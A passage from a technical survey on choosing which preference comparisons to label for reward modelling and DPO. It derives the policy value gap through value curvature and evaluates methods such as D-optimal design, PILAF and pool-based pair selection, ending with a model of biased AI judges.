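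The advantage was much smaller on human data. Liu, Shi and Sun applied the methods to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, with 3,072 features and a budget of 5,000 labels. They estimated the rationalities for 14 groups of annotators and 22 topics. Each fitted reward model then chose among two to four responses to a prompt, and the table shows the average score that people had given to its choices:

| Selection method | Batches of 50 | Batches of 100 |
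|---|---|---|
| Comparisons and annotators | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Annotators only | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Comparisons only | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Random | 68.7 | 69.3 |

Dual selection beat random selection by 1.0 and 0.5 points. D-optimal selection of comparisons alone did worse than random selection with both batch sizes. It also did worse on the hard subset of a separate benchmark of general instructions, with 83% accuracy against 85% in batches of 50 and 82% against 87% in batches of 100. With more than half as many features as labels, the large-sample formula behind the D-optimal rule may be unreliable.

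### Getting the order right

Zhao and Jun object to D- and G-optimality on different grounds, because these criteria depend on the width of an interval but not its position. If a developer wants to know only which response is better, an interval for $u$ from 2 to 6 settles the question, while a narrower one from −0.1 to 0.3 does not because it includes zero.

Their greedy rule selects the comparison with the largest value of

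$$\text{half-width of the interval}-\lvert\hat u\rvert,$$

which is how far the interval would have to shrink on each side to exclude zero. To see the advantage, take $d$ unrelated comparisons, all with $u=1$ except for one with a small difference $\varepsilon$. A G-optimal method divides its labels almost evenly and needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ of them, up to logarithmic factors. The greedy rule stops labelling the easy comparisons early and needs about $d+1/\varepsilon^2$. With $d=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, these expressions are 10,000 and 200.

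This argument is good if every ordering matters equally. It is weaker for training a policy, because confusing two nearly equal responses reduces the reward only slightly.

On Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, with a linear reward on frozen Gemma 2 features, the greedy rule predicted held-out preferences better than five alternatives. D-optimal selection did well at first but then improved slowly. *Uncertainty sampling*, which picks the comparisons with the smallest $\lvert\hat u\rvert$ and is equivalent to the entropy rule, started slowly but eventually almost matched the greedy rule with far less computation. In best-of-eight selection using the fitted rewards, the greedy rule again did best on average, though some confidence intervals for its advantage included zero.

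Uncertainty sampling failed badly in a synthetic test by Zhao and Jun, which had 60 easy comparisons in varied directions and 40 hard ones that shared a single direction apart from their small reward differences. The rule used most of its labels on the hard group and left the intervals for many easy comparisons too wide to establish their order. Because the rule ignores $g$, it can keep choosing close comparisons that measure the same direction.

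### When random selection is good enough

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested active selection in online DPO, where the current policy generates new responses throughout training. They first selected the prompts on which the policy's responses varied most, then the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. They trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters, using judges that ranged from a small reward model to GPT-5.

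Active selection gave no consistent improvement in win rate over random pairs, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long. It did sometimes prevent a collapse in accuracy on general benchmarks. When Gemma 2B was trained for harmlessness with one of the judges, average accuracy fell by 9.6 points under random selection, with a standard deviation of 15.9 between runs, and stayed level under active selection. The differences were much smaller for the stronger models.

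Oh and colleagues suggest that fresh responses from a capable policy are already varied enough for random pairs to work well, but their experiment does not test D-optimality. The active rule it uses is a form of maximum difference, which Shen and colleagues also found inferior to D-optimal selection. This rule does not consider whether earlier labels have already measured the same direction as a new pair.

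## From parameter error to lost policy value: the second Hessian

D-optimality, G-optimality and the greedy rule of Zhao and Jun all measure how well a set of comparisons determines parameters, reward differences or orderings. A developer who trains a policy cares about errors in these only to the extent that they make the policy worse. If users never ask for poems, an error in the reward for rhyme doesn't lower the policy's value. An error in the reward difference between two bad answers has almost no effect on that value if the policy would hardly ever give either answer.

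The preference loss determines how uncertain the fitted parameters $\hat\theta$ are, and the value objective $J$ determines how much policy value an error in them loses. Their Hessians affect the lost value in opposite ways, because sharp curvature in the preference loss keeps parameter errors small, while sharp curvature in $J$ increases the value lost to an error of a given size.

### The value gap as a KL divergence

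The *value gap* is $J$ of the best policy $\pi^*$ minus $J$ of the fitted policy $\hat\pi$. The identity behind DPO gives an exact formula for it. With the true reward $r^*$, the value of any policy $\pi$ on one prompt is $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The divergence is zero for the best policy, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the best possible value. Subtracting the value of $\hat\pi$ and averaging over prompts gives

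$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\beta\,\mathbb E_{x\sim\rho}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) bases its analysis of labelling budgets on this identity. The identity holds for every policy, regardless of the method that produced it or how far it is from the best one.

The divergence averages over responses from the fitted policy, so the order of the two policies matters. Suppose $\beta=0.1$, the best policy splits evenly between two responses, and the fitted policy gives one of them 99% of the time. The gap is then 0.064. Swapping the two policies raises the gap to 0.16, because half of the fitted policy's output is then a response that the best policy gives only 1% of the time.

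### The value curvature

Near the optimum, the gap is a quadratic function of the parameter error $\Delta=\hat\theta-\theta^*$. To derive it, let $s=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ at $\theta^*$. A small shift $\Delta$ multiplies the probability of a response by about $1+s^\top\Delta$ and changes its log probability by about $s^\top\Delta+\tfrac12\Delta^\top(\nabla^2\log\pi)\,\Delta$. The divergence is the average of this second quantity under the fitted policy:

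$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)\approx\mathbb E_{\pi^*}\Big[(1+s^\top\Delta)\big(s^\top\Delta+\tfrac12\Delta^\top(\nabla^2\log\pi)\,\Delta\big)\Big]\approx\Delta^\top I_\pi\Delta-\tfrac12\Delta^\top I_\pi\Delta=\tfrac12\Delta^\top I_\pi\Delta.$$

Here $I_\pi=\mathbb E[ss^\top]$, averaged over prompts as well, is the Fisher information of the policy. The linear term vanishes because $s$ averages to zero under $\pi^*$, and the average of $\nabla^2\log\pi$ is $-I_\pi$ by the same argument that proves the information equality. Multiplying by $\beta$ gives

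$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\approx\tfrac12\Delta^\top K\Delta,\qquad K=\beta I_\pi.$$

The matrix $K$, called the *value curvature*, is the negative of the Hessian of $J$ at its maximum. The Fisher information that appears in $K$ measures how much a response sampled from the policy would reveal about $\theta$. The Fisher information of a preference label is a different matrix, which equals the loss Hessian $H$ when the preference model is correct.

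Feng and colleagues differentiate $J$ directly and obtain $K$ in terms of the reward:

$$K=\frac1\beta\,\mathbb E_{x\sim\rho}\big[\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)}\big(\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y)\big)\big].$$

The two forms agree because the implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, has gradient $\beta s$. With a linear reward, $K$ is the covariance of the features among the best policy's responses to a prompt, divided by $\beta$. This form also applies to a separate reward model if the developer optimises the policy exactly for the fitted reward.

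The factor $\beta$ multiplies one formula and divides the other because one starts from an error in the policy's log probabilities and the other from an error in the reward. For a given error in the log probabilities, the lost value is proportional to $\beta$. A given error in the reward changes the log probabilities in proportion to $1/\beta$. Since the lost value is quadratic in that change, it is proportional to $\beta \cdot (1/\beta)^2 = 1/\beta$.

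*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) interprets the gap geometrically for linear rewards. The best policy's value, plotted against the true reward parameters, forms a convex surface with Hessian $K$. Any fixed policy's value is linear in those parameters, so the value of the policy fitted to $\hat\theta$ forms a plane that touches the surface at $\hat\theta$. The value gap is the height of the surface above this plane at $\theta^*$.

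Du and colleagues also prove that if $v^\top K v = 0$ for a direction $v$, moving any finite distance along $v$ leaves the policy unchanged. Such a move adds the same constant to the reward of every response to a given prompt.

Both formulas for $K$ require the policy class to contain $\pi^*$. The Hessian that Feng and colleagues derive has two more terms, each multiplied by the difference between the true and fitted rewards. These terms vanish only when the fitted reward can match the true one. If it cannot, the parameters that minimise the preference loss may not maximise $J$ even within the class, and the gap can also have a linear term.

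Some developers penalise divergence from the reference policy with a measure other than KL. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) derives the Hessian for a broad family of such measures. This Hessian is again a covariance of reward gradients, but taken under a different distribution of responses and with a weight for each prompt.

### Two responses to one prompt

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses and the best policy gives the first with probability $q$. The single parameter is the reward difference $u$, and its value curvature is $K=q(1-q)/\beta$. An error of $\delta$ in $u$ therefore costs about

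$$\frac{q(1-q)\,\delta^2}{2\beta}.$$

The table uses $\beta=0.1$, an error of 0.02 and a reference policy that gives each response half the time:

| Judges prefer the first response | Reward difference | Best policy gives the first response | $H$ | $K$ | Value gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.0005 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 88% | 0.25 | 1.05 | 0.0002 |
| 61% | 0.46 | 99% | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.00002 |
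| 73% | 1.00 | 99.995% | 0.20 | 0.0005 | 0.0000001 |

Between the first and third rows, the loss curvature falls by 5% and the value curvature by 96%. In the third row, a judge prefers the first response only 61% of the time, but with $\beta=0.1$ the best policy rarely gives the second. Labels on this pair still determine the reward difference well, but small errors in that difference now barely reduce the policy's value.

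For the evenly matched pair, an error of 0.02 moves the predicted preference only from 50% to 50.5%, but moves the policy's split from 50:50 to 55:45. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 takes 10,000 labels on this pair alone.

### The expected gap

To find the average gap, write $\Delta^\top K\Delta$ as $\mathrm{tr}(K\Delta\Delta^\top)$. With $n$ comparisons, the average of $\Delta\Delta^\top$ is about $\Omega/n$, where $\Omega=H^{-1}VH^{-1}$ is the sandwich covariance derived earlier. Hence

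$$\mathbb E\big[J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\big]\approx\frac{\mathrm{tr}(K\Omega)}{2n}.$$

The trace weights the variance in each direction of parameter space by how much errors in that direction reduce policy value, then sums over directions. For the evenly matched pair, $K=2.5$ and $\Omega=4$, so the expected gap is $5/n$.

The same set of labels can be good enough for one policy and poor for another. Return to the 1,000 comparisons on length and headings, of which 900 have $g=(1,1)$ and 100 have $g=(1,-1)$. The judges are indifferent to both features, so the best policy is the reference policy. With $\beta=1$:

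| Responses from the best policy | Expected value gap |
|---|---|
| 45% long with headings, 45% short without, 5% each of the other two kinds | 0.0010 |
| 25% of each kind | 0.0028 |
| 45% long without headings, 45% short with them, 5% each of the other two kinds | 0.0046 |

The expected gap is more than four times as large in the bottom row as in the top row, because the policy in the bottom row mostly chooses between responses whose reward difference is $\theta_1-\theta_2$, which the labels determine imprecisely.

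A test on new comparisons from the same design would not reveal this difference. The expected preference loss at $\hat\theta$ exceeds its minimum by about $\tfrac12\Delta^\top H\Delta$. For a correct model with $d$ parameters and independent labels, this excess averages $d/(2n)$, which is 0.001 in every row.

Du and colleagues used simulations to check a trace formula of this kind. Their model had one reward parameter and one parameter for the bias of an AI judge. They used between 240 and 15,360 labels from the judge and an equal number from people. The average gap over 6,000 repetitions was close to the predicted value.

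Since the formula contains the full sandwich covariance, it also covers labels that break the information equality. If correlation between one annotator's labels multiplies $\Omega$ by 2.8, the expected gap grows by the same factor. An AI judge may report a probability, such as 0.7, rather than pick a winner. Du and colleagues prove that if those reports average to the model's probability for each comparison, $H$ stays the same and $V$ is no larger than with ordinary labels. Replacing $\Omega$ with the inverse Hessian then gives an upper limit on the expected gap.

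### How much the gap varies

Another set of labels would give a different gap. For large $n$, the estimation error is normal, so the gap is a quadratic function of normal variables. Rotating and rescaling the parameters gives

$$n\,\big[J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\big]\;\to\;\frac12\sum_{j=1}^d\lambda_jZ_j^2,$$

where the $Z_j$ are independent standard normal variables and the $\lambda_j$ are the eigenvalues of $K\Omega$. Each $Z_j^2$ has a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, and its weight $\lambda_j$ is the variance in one direction times the cost of errors there.

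In the length and headings example, the weights in the top row of the table are 1 and 1. In the bottom row they are 9 and 0.11, so one direction accounts for nearly all of the gap. In 5% of repetitions, the gap exceeds 0.003 in the top row and 0.017 in the bottom row.

If $\Omega=cK^{-1}$ for some constant $c$, every weight equals $c$, and the gap is $c/(2n)$ times a chi-square variable with $d$ degrees of freedom. Parameter errors are then smallest in the directions where an error of a given size loses the most policy value, and every direction contributes equally to the expected gap.

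The standard deviation of this gap is $\sqrt{2/d}$ times its mean. With 4,096 parameters that is 2.2%, so nearly every set of labels would give about the same gap. A tail bound in the proof by Feng and colleagues shows that the chance of the gap exceeding its mean by 10% is below one in 10,000. They also prove that, under a sampling scheme they propose, the gap is asymptotically no larger than a multiple of such a chi-square variable. The multiple depends on $\beta$ and on how much the rewards vary.

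### Near-tied responses from the best policy

One design makes $\Omega$ nearly proportional to $K^{-1}$. Suppose a developer could draw both responses in each comparison independently from the best policy, with the same prompts that users send. The covariance of a difference between two independent draws is twice the covariance of one draw, so

$$\mathbb E[gg^\top]=2\,\mathbb E_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi^*}(\nabla_\theta r_\theta)\big]=2\beta K.$$

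If the two responses are nearly tied, the weight $\sigma'(u)$ is close to 1/4 and $H\approx\tfrac{\beta}{2}K$. With a correct preference model and independent labels, $\Omega=H^{-1}\approx\tfrac2\beta K^{-1}$, and the expected gap is

$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}(K\Omega)}{2n}\approx\frac{d}{\beta n}.$$

Near-ties are plausible when $\beta$ is small. For $\beta=0.1$, even if training changes the ratio of two responses' probabilities by a factor of 100, their rewards differ by only 0.46 and $\sigma'(u)$ is 0.24.

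The formula doesn't depend on how evenly the best policy divides its probability between responses. With two responses and $q=0.5$, half of the drawn pairs contain the same response twice and are useless, so the gap is $1/(\beta n)$ rather than the $1/(2\beta n)$ we would get by always comparing the two. With $q=0.99$, only 2% of the pairs contain both responses. The reward difference is then much less certain, but an error in it lowers the policy's value less, by the same factor.

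For a reward with 4,096 features and $\beta=0.1$, reaching an expected gap of 0.01 would take about 4.1 million comparisons. With 160,000 comparisons, the formula gives a gap of 0.26, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 2.6 between the fitted and the best policy. That is too large for the quadratic approximation, which needs $d/(\beta^2n)$ to be small, so $n$ has to be much larger than about 410,000 here.

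### Errors that the expansion leaves out

*Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) proves that the quadratic approximation to the KL divergence between two nearby policies leaves out a remainder of order $\|\Delta\|^3$. That work puts the two policies in the opposite order, which makes no difference to the quadratic term. The remainder vanishes faster than the main term as labels accumulate, but it can dominate when the reward error is comparable to $\beta$. For two responses and $\beta=0.1$:

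| Best policy's split | Error in the reward difference | Quadratic approximation | Exact gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 0.02 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| 50:50 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.033 |
| 50:50 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.065 |
| 99:1 | −0.02 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
| 99:1 | −0.2 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| 99:1 | −0.5 | 0.012 | 0.21 |

The approximation overstates the loss when the best policy splits evenly between the two responses, since even an infinite reward estimate would lose only $\beta\log2\approx0.069$. It can greatly understate the loss when the best policy strongly prefers one response, because a large error leads the fitted policy to give the wrong response often.

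Han, Goyal and Ma prove bounds that also hold for large errors, as long as the parameters and rewards are bounded. With a linear reward, the gap lies between two fixed multiples of $\Delta^\top I_\pi\Delta$. With a nonlinear reward, only the upper bound holds, since two distant parameter vectors can produce almost the same policy.

Bias in the labels causes a loss of policy value that more labels do not remove. Suppose two responses are equally good, but an AI judge prefers the first 51% of the time. The fitted reward difference converges to 0.04 instead of zero, which lowers policy value by 0.002 when $\beta=0.1$. With 2,500 labels, the expected loss from noise is also 0.002, so with more labels than that, bias causes the larger loss. For a linear reward, Du and colleagues show that the loss from bias depends on how the judge's errors line up with the gradient differences in the design,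 so errors that cancel in one set of comparisons may not cancel in another.

A reward model that cannot represent the true reward also causes a lasting loss. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) gives an example with three responses in which the best linear reward leads to a uniform policy, although the best policy is not uniform. The gap remains even when the preference probabilities are known exactly. DPO finds the best policy in this example because its policy class contains every distribution over the three responses. If preferences are cyclic, there is no true reward and $J$ is undefined.

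The quadratic approximation is also unreliable for responses that the best policy rarely gives. Suppose the best policy gives a certain response once in 10,000 times, and the fitted reward for that response is too high by 1.5. $K$ puts almost no weight on this error, so the approximation gives a gap of 0.001. But with $\beta=0.1$, optimising the fitted reward multiplies the odds of the response by $e^{15}$, about 3.3 million. The fitted policy then gives it 99.7% of the time, and the true gap is 0.92. If the developer drew the labelled pairs from the best policy, only about one comparison in 5,000 would include the response.

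A guarantee for large errors therefore needs an assumption about which responses the labelled data cover. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) bounds the gap by the average squared reward error under a policy between the best and the fitted one. Replacing that policy with the reference policy requires a coverage assumption. According to *SquareχPO* (2025), guarantees for DPO require the data to cover the responses of every policy in the class. The variant χPO, which adds a chi-squared penalty for moving away from the reference policy, requires coverage of only one policy.

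## Choosing comparisons for the sake of the policy

With a correct preference model and independent labels, the expected value gap is about $\mathrm{tr}(KH^{-1})/2n$. A developer who cares only about the policy can look for the design that makes this trace smallest. Given the information matrix $\mathcal I$ of the labels so far, one more label lowers $\mathrm{tr}(K\mathcal I^{-1})$ by

$$\frac{\sigma'(u)\;g^\top\mathcal I^{-1}K\,\mathcal I^{-1}g}{1+\sigma'(u)\,g^\top\mathcal I^{-1}g}.$$

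The vector $\mathcal I^{-1}g$ is the direction in which the label moves the fitted parameters, and $K$ converts that movement into policy value.

In the data on length and headings, another label of the rare kind, with $g=(1,-1)$, scores about nine times as high under D-optimality as one of the common kind, whatever the policy does. The trace criterion gives the same ratio if the best policy mostly chooses between long responses with headings and short ones without. The ratio rises to about 80 if the policy gives all four kinds of response equally often, and to about 720 if it mostly chooses between long responses without headings and short ones with them.

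$K$ depends on the best policy, which the developer doesn't have yet, so every method below uses a substitute, such as the current policy, the reference policy or an estimate from older data.

### How PILAF generates pairs

Developers usually draw both responses in a comparison from the current policy $\pi_\theta$. If that policy were optimal, the average of $gg^\top$ over such pairs would be $2\beta K$, so the gradient differences would have the right proportions. But the loss Hessian averages $\sigma'(u)\,gg^\top$, and $\sigma'(u)$ gives lopsided pairs less weight. Feng and colleagues designed PILAF (Policy-Interpolated Learning for Aligned Feedback) to correct this by generating lopsided pairs more often.

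The theoretical version, T-PILAF, tilts the current policy in two directions using its own implicit reward $r_\theta$:

$$\pi^+(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,e^{r_\theta(x,y)}}{Z^+(x)},\qquad \pi^-(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,e^{-r_\theta(x,y)}}{Z^-(x)}.$$

The constants $Z^+$ and $Z^-$ make the probabilities add up to one. With probability $Z^+Z^-/(1+Z^+Z^-)$, the method draws one response from $\pi^+$ and the other from $\pi^-$. Otherwise it draws both from $\pi_\theta$. Adding the two cases and averaging over the order of the responses, the probability of a pair is its probability under ordinary sampling times

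$$\frac{2+e^{u}+e^{-u}}{2(1+Z^+Z^-)}=\frac{1}{2(1+Z^+Z^-)}\cdot\frac{1}{\sigma'(u)}.$$

The last factor cancels the $\sigma'(u)$ in the Hessian exactly, as long as the current reward differences are correct:

| Predicted chance that the better response wins | Information per label, $\sigma'(u)$ | Sampling frequency relative to a tie | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| 73% | 0.197 | 1.3 | 0.25 |
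| 88% | 0.105 | 2.4 | 0.25 |
| 95% | 0.045 | 5.5 | 0.25 |

T-PILAF also weights each prompt's loss in proportion to $1+Z^+Z^-$, which cancels the remaining constant and keeps the prompts in their original proportions.

Feng and colleagues draw two conclusions from this cancellation. The first is that dividing by $\sigma'(u)$ makes a step down the preference loss approximately a step up $J$. The gradient of the expected preference loss contains $\sigma(u^*)-\sigma(u)$, the gap between true and predicted probabilities, while the gradient of $J$ contains $u^*-u$, the gap between true and predicted reward differences. For small errors, $\sigma(u^*)-\sigma(u)\approx\sigma'(u)(u^*-u)$, so the division turns one gradient into the other, up to a constant. The remainder is of second order in the reward error, but the bound on it grows like $e^{2R}$ if rewards can be as large as $R$.

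The other conclusion concerns the covariance. If some parameter reproduces the true reward, then

$$\Omega\preceq C\,K^{-1}$$

for a constant $C$, meaning that the variance of every linear combination of parameters is at most what $CK^{-1}$ would give. The constant depends on $\beta$, on the prompt weights and on how badly the current policy can mistake a lopsided pair for a close one. The proof also replaces the current policy with the best one in its final line, without justifying the step. The bound is therefore most convincing late in training, when the two policies are similar.

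### Is the rule optimal?

Feng and colleagues call their sampling optimal, but an upper bound on the covariance does not show that no other design has a smaller expected gap. A two-parameter example shows that matching the information to $K$ does not minimise the trace. Suppose $K=\mathrm{diag}(9,1)$, and a developer can divide one unit of information per label between the two parameters, giving $H=\mathrm{diag}(s,1-s)$. Then

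$$\mathrm{tr}(KH^{-1})=\frac9s+\frac1{1-s}.$$

| Information on each parameter | Contribution of each parameter | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 (proportional to $K$) | 10 and 10 | 20 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 (ignoring $K$) | 18 and 2 | 20 |
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 12 and 4 | 16 |

The best shares are proportional to the square roots of the value curvatures, here 3 to 1. Each additional unit of information on a parameter helps less than the one before, so the parameter that matters most should get less than a share proportional to its curvature. The first two rows tie because, with $d$ parameters and the same kind of budget, matching $K$ and ignoring it both give $d$ times the trace of $K$.

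The length and headings example is the same case, with the sum and difference of the two parameters as the coordinates. If the best policy mostly chooses between long responses with headings and short ones without them, the existing split of 900 and 100 labels matches $K$ and gives an expected gap of 0.0010. A split of 500 and 500 also gives 0.0010, while 750 and 250 gives 0.0008.

Matching protects against the worst direction. The largest contribution in the table is 10 with matched information, 12 with the best average design and 18 with the even split. Matching also gives the value gap the same chi-square form whatever the true reward is. But this protection has little effect on moderately bad outcomes. In the example, the design with the smallest trace also has the lower 95th percentile, and matching gives a smaller gap only in the worst outcomes, which have a probability below one in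 a thousand.

The budget in this example is an idealisation, since a real label carries less information when the outcome is predictable. T-PILAF spends more labels on exactly those outcomes. Suppose judges value one feature, accuracy, at 3 units of reward and are indifferent to several features of style. The best policy gives each feature half the time, independently of the others, and $\beta=1$. If the current policy is already the best one, the expected gaps are:

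| Features of style | Ordinary sampling | T-PILAF |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7.2/n$ | $6.5/n$ |
| 10 | $22/n$ | $36/n$ |
| 100 | $175/n$ | $330/n$ |

Pairs that differ in accuracy are lopsided, so T-PILAF selects them more often and determines the reward for accuracy more precisely. The labels on these pairs carry little information about style, though, and when style has many features, the precision lost on style outweighs the precision gained on accuracy. The methods barely differ when rewards are close, as they tend to be when $\beta$ is small. At a reward difference of 0.46, for example, T-PILAF gives a pair only about 5% more weight than it gives a tie.

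The result on gradients gives a separate reason to use PILAF. Language-model training usually stops after a limited number of steps, so it helps if each step raises $J$. The path would not matter if training always reached the minimum, because all designs that cover the necessary directions have the same minimum with unlimited data and a correct model.

### PILAF in training runs

The constants $Z^+$ and $Z^-$ are sums over all possible responses, so the practical version of PILAF sets them to one. Half of the pairs then come from $\pi_\theta$ alone, and the other half from $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$. It generates a response from the tilted policies token by token, by mixing the *logits* (the scores that a network converts into token probabilities) of the current and reference models. For $\pi^+$ the mixture is

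$$(1+\beta)\,h_\theta-\beta\,h_{\mathrm{ref}},$$

which exaggerates what training has changed so far. For $\pi^-$ it is $(1-\beta)h_\theta+\beta h_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which moves back towards the reference. With $\beta=0.1$, if the current model gives a token ten times its reference probability, $\pi^+$ favours that token by a further factor of 1.26 before normalisation. This construction assumes that the link between reward and policy holds for unfinished responses as well as complete ones.

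Tilted responses use both networks, so a pair requires three units of generation on average instead of two. The number of labels stays the same.

Feng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO on prompts from HH-RLHF, with $\beta=0.1$. Skywork, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, labeled the preference pairs under the Bradley–Terry model and scored the final policies on about 8,550 test prompts. In the iterative experiment, the current policy generated a full set of pairs before each round of training. All methods started from the same policy after one round of ordinary sampling, because PILAF is identical to ordinary sampling when the current and reference policies are the same. In the online experiment, new labels arrived at every training step.

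The baselines included two alternatives to ordinary sampling. Best-of-8 generates eight responses and compares those with the highest and lowest implicit reward. The hybrid method compares a response from the current policy with one from the reference policy, and also modifies the DPO loss.

| Sampling | Iterative: reward | KL | $J$ | Online: reward | KL | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −10.16 | 35.20 | −13.68 | −4.96 | 21.50 | −7.11 |
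| Best-of-8 | −10.13 | 32.38 | −13.37 | −5.54 | 12.35 | −6.77 |
| Hybrid | −10.51 | 22.86 | −12.80 | −6.42 | 16.46 | −8.96 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.01 | −12.30 | −4.88 | 15.42 | −6.42 |

PILAF had the highest $J$ in both experiments. The hybrid method's published $J$ in the online experiment seems to be an error, since the method's reward and KL divergence give −8.07, but it ranks last either way. In the iterative experiment, PILAF reached the baselines' final rewards about halfway through training, which Feng and colleagues describe as needing roughly 40% less labeling and computation.

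Most of PILAF's advantage over ordinary sampling comes from staying closer to the reference policy. The smaller KL penalty accounts for about three quarters of the improvement in $J$ in the iterative experiment and nearly nine tenths in the online one. Another experiment started from a policy that had overfitted to a fixed dataset. Under ordinary sampling, the policy's KL divergence rose quickly while its reward gains faded. PILAF eventually achieved a higher reward with a much lower divergence.

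These runs are good evidence that the method can help when its assumptions about labels hold exactly. They don't test the claim of statistical optimality, because no baseline design minimises the trace. The tables also don't show variation between runs, so it is hard to judge how reliable the smaller differences are.

### Selecting pairs from a fixed pool

PILAF gives no guidance for the first round of labelling, before the policy has moved away from its reference. Han and colleagues study this round in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* Because generating responses is cheap compared with human labelling, they sample a large pool of responses to each prompt from the reference policy, then choose which pairs to send to annotators in a single batch.

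They measure a design $D$ by

$$\mathrm{tr}\big(I_\pi\Sigma_D^\dagger\big),\qquad \Sigma_D=\mathbb E_D[gg^\top],$$

where $I_\pi=K/\beta$ is the Fisher information of the best policy and $\dagger$ denotes the pseudoinverse. For a DPO policy and enough labels, they prove that the value gap is at most a constant times this trace divided by $n$, with high probability. They also prove a lower limit for every possible estimator. Averaged over a smooth prior on the true parameters, the expected gap is at least $\beta/2n$ times the average trace. The upper bound requires that some parameter reproduces the best policy, that rewards are bounded, and that the design covers every direction that comparisons can identify.

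The two bounds match in order but not in their constants. $\Sigma_D$ leaves out the variance factor $\sigma'(u)$, which the proofs absorb into the constants by assuming bounded rewards. Since this factor is at most 1/4, the large-sample gap is at least four times the lower limit, and much larger if one option is strongly preferred in most pairs.

For one prompt with a separate score for each response, the criterion has an intuitive form. If the best policy gives response $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the expected gap is approximately

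$$\frac1{2\beta}\sum_{i<j}\pi_i\pi_j\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat u_i-\hat u_j).$$

Uncertainty about a pair is costly in proportion to how often two independent draws from the policy would produce that pair. But this does not mean that a developer should label pairs in that proportion. Suppose there are three responses with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, judges are indifferent between them, and $\beta=0.1$:

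| Way of selecting pairs | Common and middle | Common and rare | Middle and rare | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw two different responses from the policy | 90% | 10% | 0.2% | $3.8/n$ |
| All pairs equally | 33% | 33% | 33% | $3.6/n$ |
| Minimise the trace | 70% | 18% | 12% | $2.8/n$ |

Drawing comparisons from the policy takes about 35% more labels than the best design to reach the same expected gap, because it wastes labels on a pair whose reward difference is already well determined.

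Leaving out $\sigma'(u)$ usually adds only modestly to the number of labels needed. Consider two unrelated features with the same value curvature. Judges are indifferent to the first. In comparisons that test the second, they choose the option it favors 90% of the time. The criterion of Han and colleagues splits the labels equally between the features, which needs 6% more labels than a split that accounts for $\sigma'(u)$. If judges choose the favored option 99% of the time, the equal split needs 45% more.

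The trace also depends on the unknown true parameters. Han and colleagues evaluate it at the reference policy instead, and prove that the resulting plug-in design is nearly as good as the ideal one if training moves the parameters only a short distance. This is a natural choice before any labels exist, but it is less suitable if the best policy often gives responses that the reference policy rarely gives.

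Their simulations follow the theory's assumptions. With one score per response and small reward differences, the plug-in design had almost the same value gap as the ideal design. Uniform selection needed more labels, and selection by reference probability barely improved as the budget grew. In another simulation, with 12 features and 16 responses to each of 200 prompts, the plug-in design's gap was 4% to 44% smaller than that of Dope, a design for learning rankings, and 58% to 61% smaller than that of ActiveDPO, an active-learning method that had to choose all its pairs in one batch.

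Han and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews, using only 175 comparisons and a sentiment classifier in place of human judgement. In one version, they used the design to choose 175 prompts from 1,000, each with two responses. In the other, they used it to choose one pair from eight responses to each of 175 prompts. Both versions gave a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than arbitrary selection.

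The largest test used Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, and 160,800 existing comparisons from Anthropic's HH dataset. Han and colleagues trained policies on 80,400 or 96,480 of these comparisons, and GPT-4.1 compared the policies' answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. Policies trained on selected comparisons had higher win rates than those trained on arbitrary ones at all three sampling temperatures. But arbitrary selection is a weak baseline, and neither language-model experiment included D-optimal selection. The two experiments therefore support choosing comparisons carefully, but do not isolate the benefit of weighting errors by policy value.

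### When an AI judge is biased

An AI judge can label many more comparisons than people can, but its preferences may differ systematically from theirs. Du and colleagues model this difference by assuming that people prefer the first response with probability $\sigma(X^\top\theta)$, where $X$ is the difference in features, and that the AI judge prefers it with probability $\sigma(X^\top\theta+W^\top a)$. The vector $W$ lists features that might bias the judge, such as a difference in length, and $a$ gives the strength of each bias.

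Calibrating the judge beforehand may not be enough, since errors that cancel in the calibration data may not cancel in the selected comparisons. Du and colleagues therefore estimate $\theta$ and $a$ together, using a small set of human labels and a larger set from the judge. The information matrix then has four blocks:

$$\begin{pmatrix}A&C\\C^\top&D\end{pmatrix}.$$

Here $A$ is the information about the reward if the bias were known, $D$ is the information about the bias if the reward were known, and $C$ measures how far the two overlap. The information about the reward that remains after estimating the bias is

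$$A-CD^{-1}C^\top,$$

which is called the *Schur complement* of $D$.

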